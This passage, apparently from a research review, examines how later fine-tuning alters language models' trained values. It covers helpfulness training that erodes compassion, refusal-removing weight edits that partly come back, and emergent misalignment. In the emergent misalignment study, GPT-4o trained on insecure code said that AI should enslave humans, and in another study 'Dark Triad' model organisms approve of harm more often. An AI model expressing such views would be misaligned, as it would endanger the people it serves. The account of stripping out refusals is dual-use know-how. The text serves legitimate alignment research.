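Their evidence on preferences is more relevant. They told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which it had chosen, and used its choices to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on a character with a deep love for all living beings. Training data that clearly favored certain traits made the preferences of models from three companies much more alike, so their original preferences can't have been very hard to change.

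### What later training removes

In 2024, researchers proposed that language models are "elastic", meaning that they resist post-training and tend to drift back toward their pretrained behavior when trained further. They suggested that this happens because pretraining uses far more data and so affects the model more strongly. Newer experiments suggest that the content of the later training also matters a great deal, which the difference in data volume would not explain by itself.

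Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had trained on 3,000 synthetic examples of compassionate reasoning about animals. They trained copies of it further on either general helpfulness data or coding data. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 examples and reinforcement learning used 1,500. A judge model then scored the answers to 30 English questions from ANIMA, a benchmark of moral consideration for animals:

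| Later training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Helpfulness data | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Coding data | 65.2% | 30.3% |

In supervised fine-tuning, helpfulness data lowered the score by about 25 points, while coding data had no significant effect. In reinforcement learning, however, coding data halved the score, so training on coding data doesn't reliably preserve a trained value. Helpfulness data lowered the score even more in reinforcement learning, but the two versions used different reward models, which could explain some of the difference.

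Seawell and colleagues found that helpfulness training removed much of the measured compassion from a model previously trained for compassion. They write that compassion fell below the level of the "untrained base model", but that base model had already had the compassion training, so the result doesn't show that the model ended up less compassionate than an ordinary Llama.

Some of the drop may have occurred because the model's answers got worse in general. Supervised fine-tuning on helpfulness data reduced the model's score on ANIMA's control questions from 56% to 22%, and Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that the helpfulness dataset has quality problems. They also report that helpfulness training harmed moral reasoning more broadly, but this evidence is weak. On 67 English questions from a second benchmark, the coding version scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness version in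 one run but only 2.8 points higher in another.

### Suppression and erasure

Later training could erase a value or only suppress it, so that the model still has it but rarely expresses it. Seawell and colleagues suggest that compassion may be suppressed, yet they also describe helpfulness training as overwriting the model's moral representations. Their results are consistent with both suppression and erasure.

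In one of the paper's examples, a farmer asks about options for managing wild horses, including a cull. The version trained on helpfulness data lists methods, permits and costs, and doesn't mention ethics. The training may have removed the model's concern for the horses, or it may have taught the model that a helpful answer sticks to practical matters. The score also fell on questions in other languages, from 38.6% to 22.9%, although the later training was all in English. So the change is not tied to English wording, but either explanation could account for that. Asking the model directly to consider the horses' interests would help tell the two explanations apart. So would retraining it on a few examples of compassion, since a suppressed value should return faster than the model first learned it.

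Glass and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a suppressed behavior can return. They took five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, and built an edit into the weights that removed or weakened the direction for refusing harmful requests. They then trained the edited models on ordinary data. These are the average refusal rates:

| Stage | Refusal rate |
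|---|---|
| Original models | 90% |
| After the edit | 6% |
| Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | 61% |
| Edit, then reinforcement learning | 7% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed an average of 69% of the edit's effect, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. The same training hardly changed the refusal rate of models without the edit, so it was restoring behavior the edit had blocked.

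The obvious explanation is that training reversed the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues compared the change that training made to the weights, T, with the change that the edit had made, E:

fraction reversed = −⟨T, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

Here ⟨T, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two changes. The fraction is 1 if training exactly undoes the edit and 0 if it leaves the edit alone. It never exceeded 0.0079. The models had evidently learned another way to refuse, which Glass and colleagues didn't trace. A developer who checks only that an edit is still in the weights could therefore wrongly conclude that it still works.

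The results don't fit a general drift back to pretraining. After an edit that reduced refusals, supervised fine-tuning brought them back, but some of the training examples directly reinforced refusing. An edit that made answers shorter kept 73% of its effect under the same training, which had little in it that opposed short answers. Models also varied widely, with Llama 3 8B keeping 56% of the refusal edit's effect and SOLAR 10.7B keeping none.

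Refusal and brevity are not moral theories, and none of these studies ran a comparable experiment with one. Such an experiment would train a model toward utilitarianism, as in *MoralReason*, and then train it further on unrelated material, with and without a few deontological answers. If those few answers brought back the old verdicts on all kinds of cases, the first training had probably only suppressed the model's original style of reasoning.

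### Narrow training with broad effects

Later training can also change a model's values when the training data has nothing to do with values. In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported the insecure-code result that Marks and colleagues cite. They analyzed it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model, according to a summary by Nature Asia. One answer was that AI should enslave humans. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

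In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then retrained them on the right answers. On a moral foundations questionnaire scored from −0.5 (full agreement with the original model's main leaning) to 0.5 (the opposite leaning), the average went from −0.17 to 0.09 after the wrong answers and to −0.30 after the right ones. Training on insecure code had weaker and less consistent effects.

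The models trained on wrong answers ended up close to neutral rather than with reversed values. They may also have learned to answer questions incorrectly in general, including those on the questionnaire. Retraining repaired the models' self-reports more than their behavior. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for harmful intentions fell from 0.92 to 0.09, but the score for harmful answers fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, mostly because the two smaller models recovered poorly.

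In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the earlier role-play test with 100 characters on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest possible rating in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. All four models' ratings also became less repeatable, with robustness falling by 75% on average. But training on secure code reduced robustness by 60%, so most of the loss doesn't require harmful data. The effect of insecure code shows more clearly in the size of the differences between repeated ratings. When ratings varied, they usually differed by one point after training on secure code, but often by two or more after training on insecure code.

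A model can come to approve of harm more often without becoming more utilitarian. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained models on items from tests of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, sometimes as few as 36. Approval of harm rose from 49.6% to 71.9% in dilemmas where the harm would bring about a better outcome. It also rose, from 22.3% to 44.3%, in similar dilemmas where both utilitarianism and deontology forbid the harm.

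Psychologists use such pairs of dilemmas to separate two influences on an answer. Let U be the chance that outcomes decide it, and D the chance that a ban on harm decides it when outcomes don't. Then:

rejection of harm when both theories forbid it = U + (1 − U)D

rejection of harm when the theories conflict = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, which was 77.7% − 50.4% = 27.3% before training and 55.7% − 28.1% = 27.6% afterwards. D fell from about 69% to 39%. On this estimate, the models became less opposed to harm but gave no more weight to outcomes than before.
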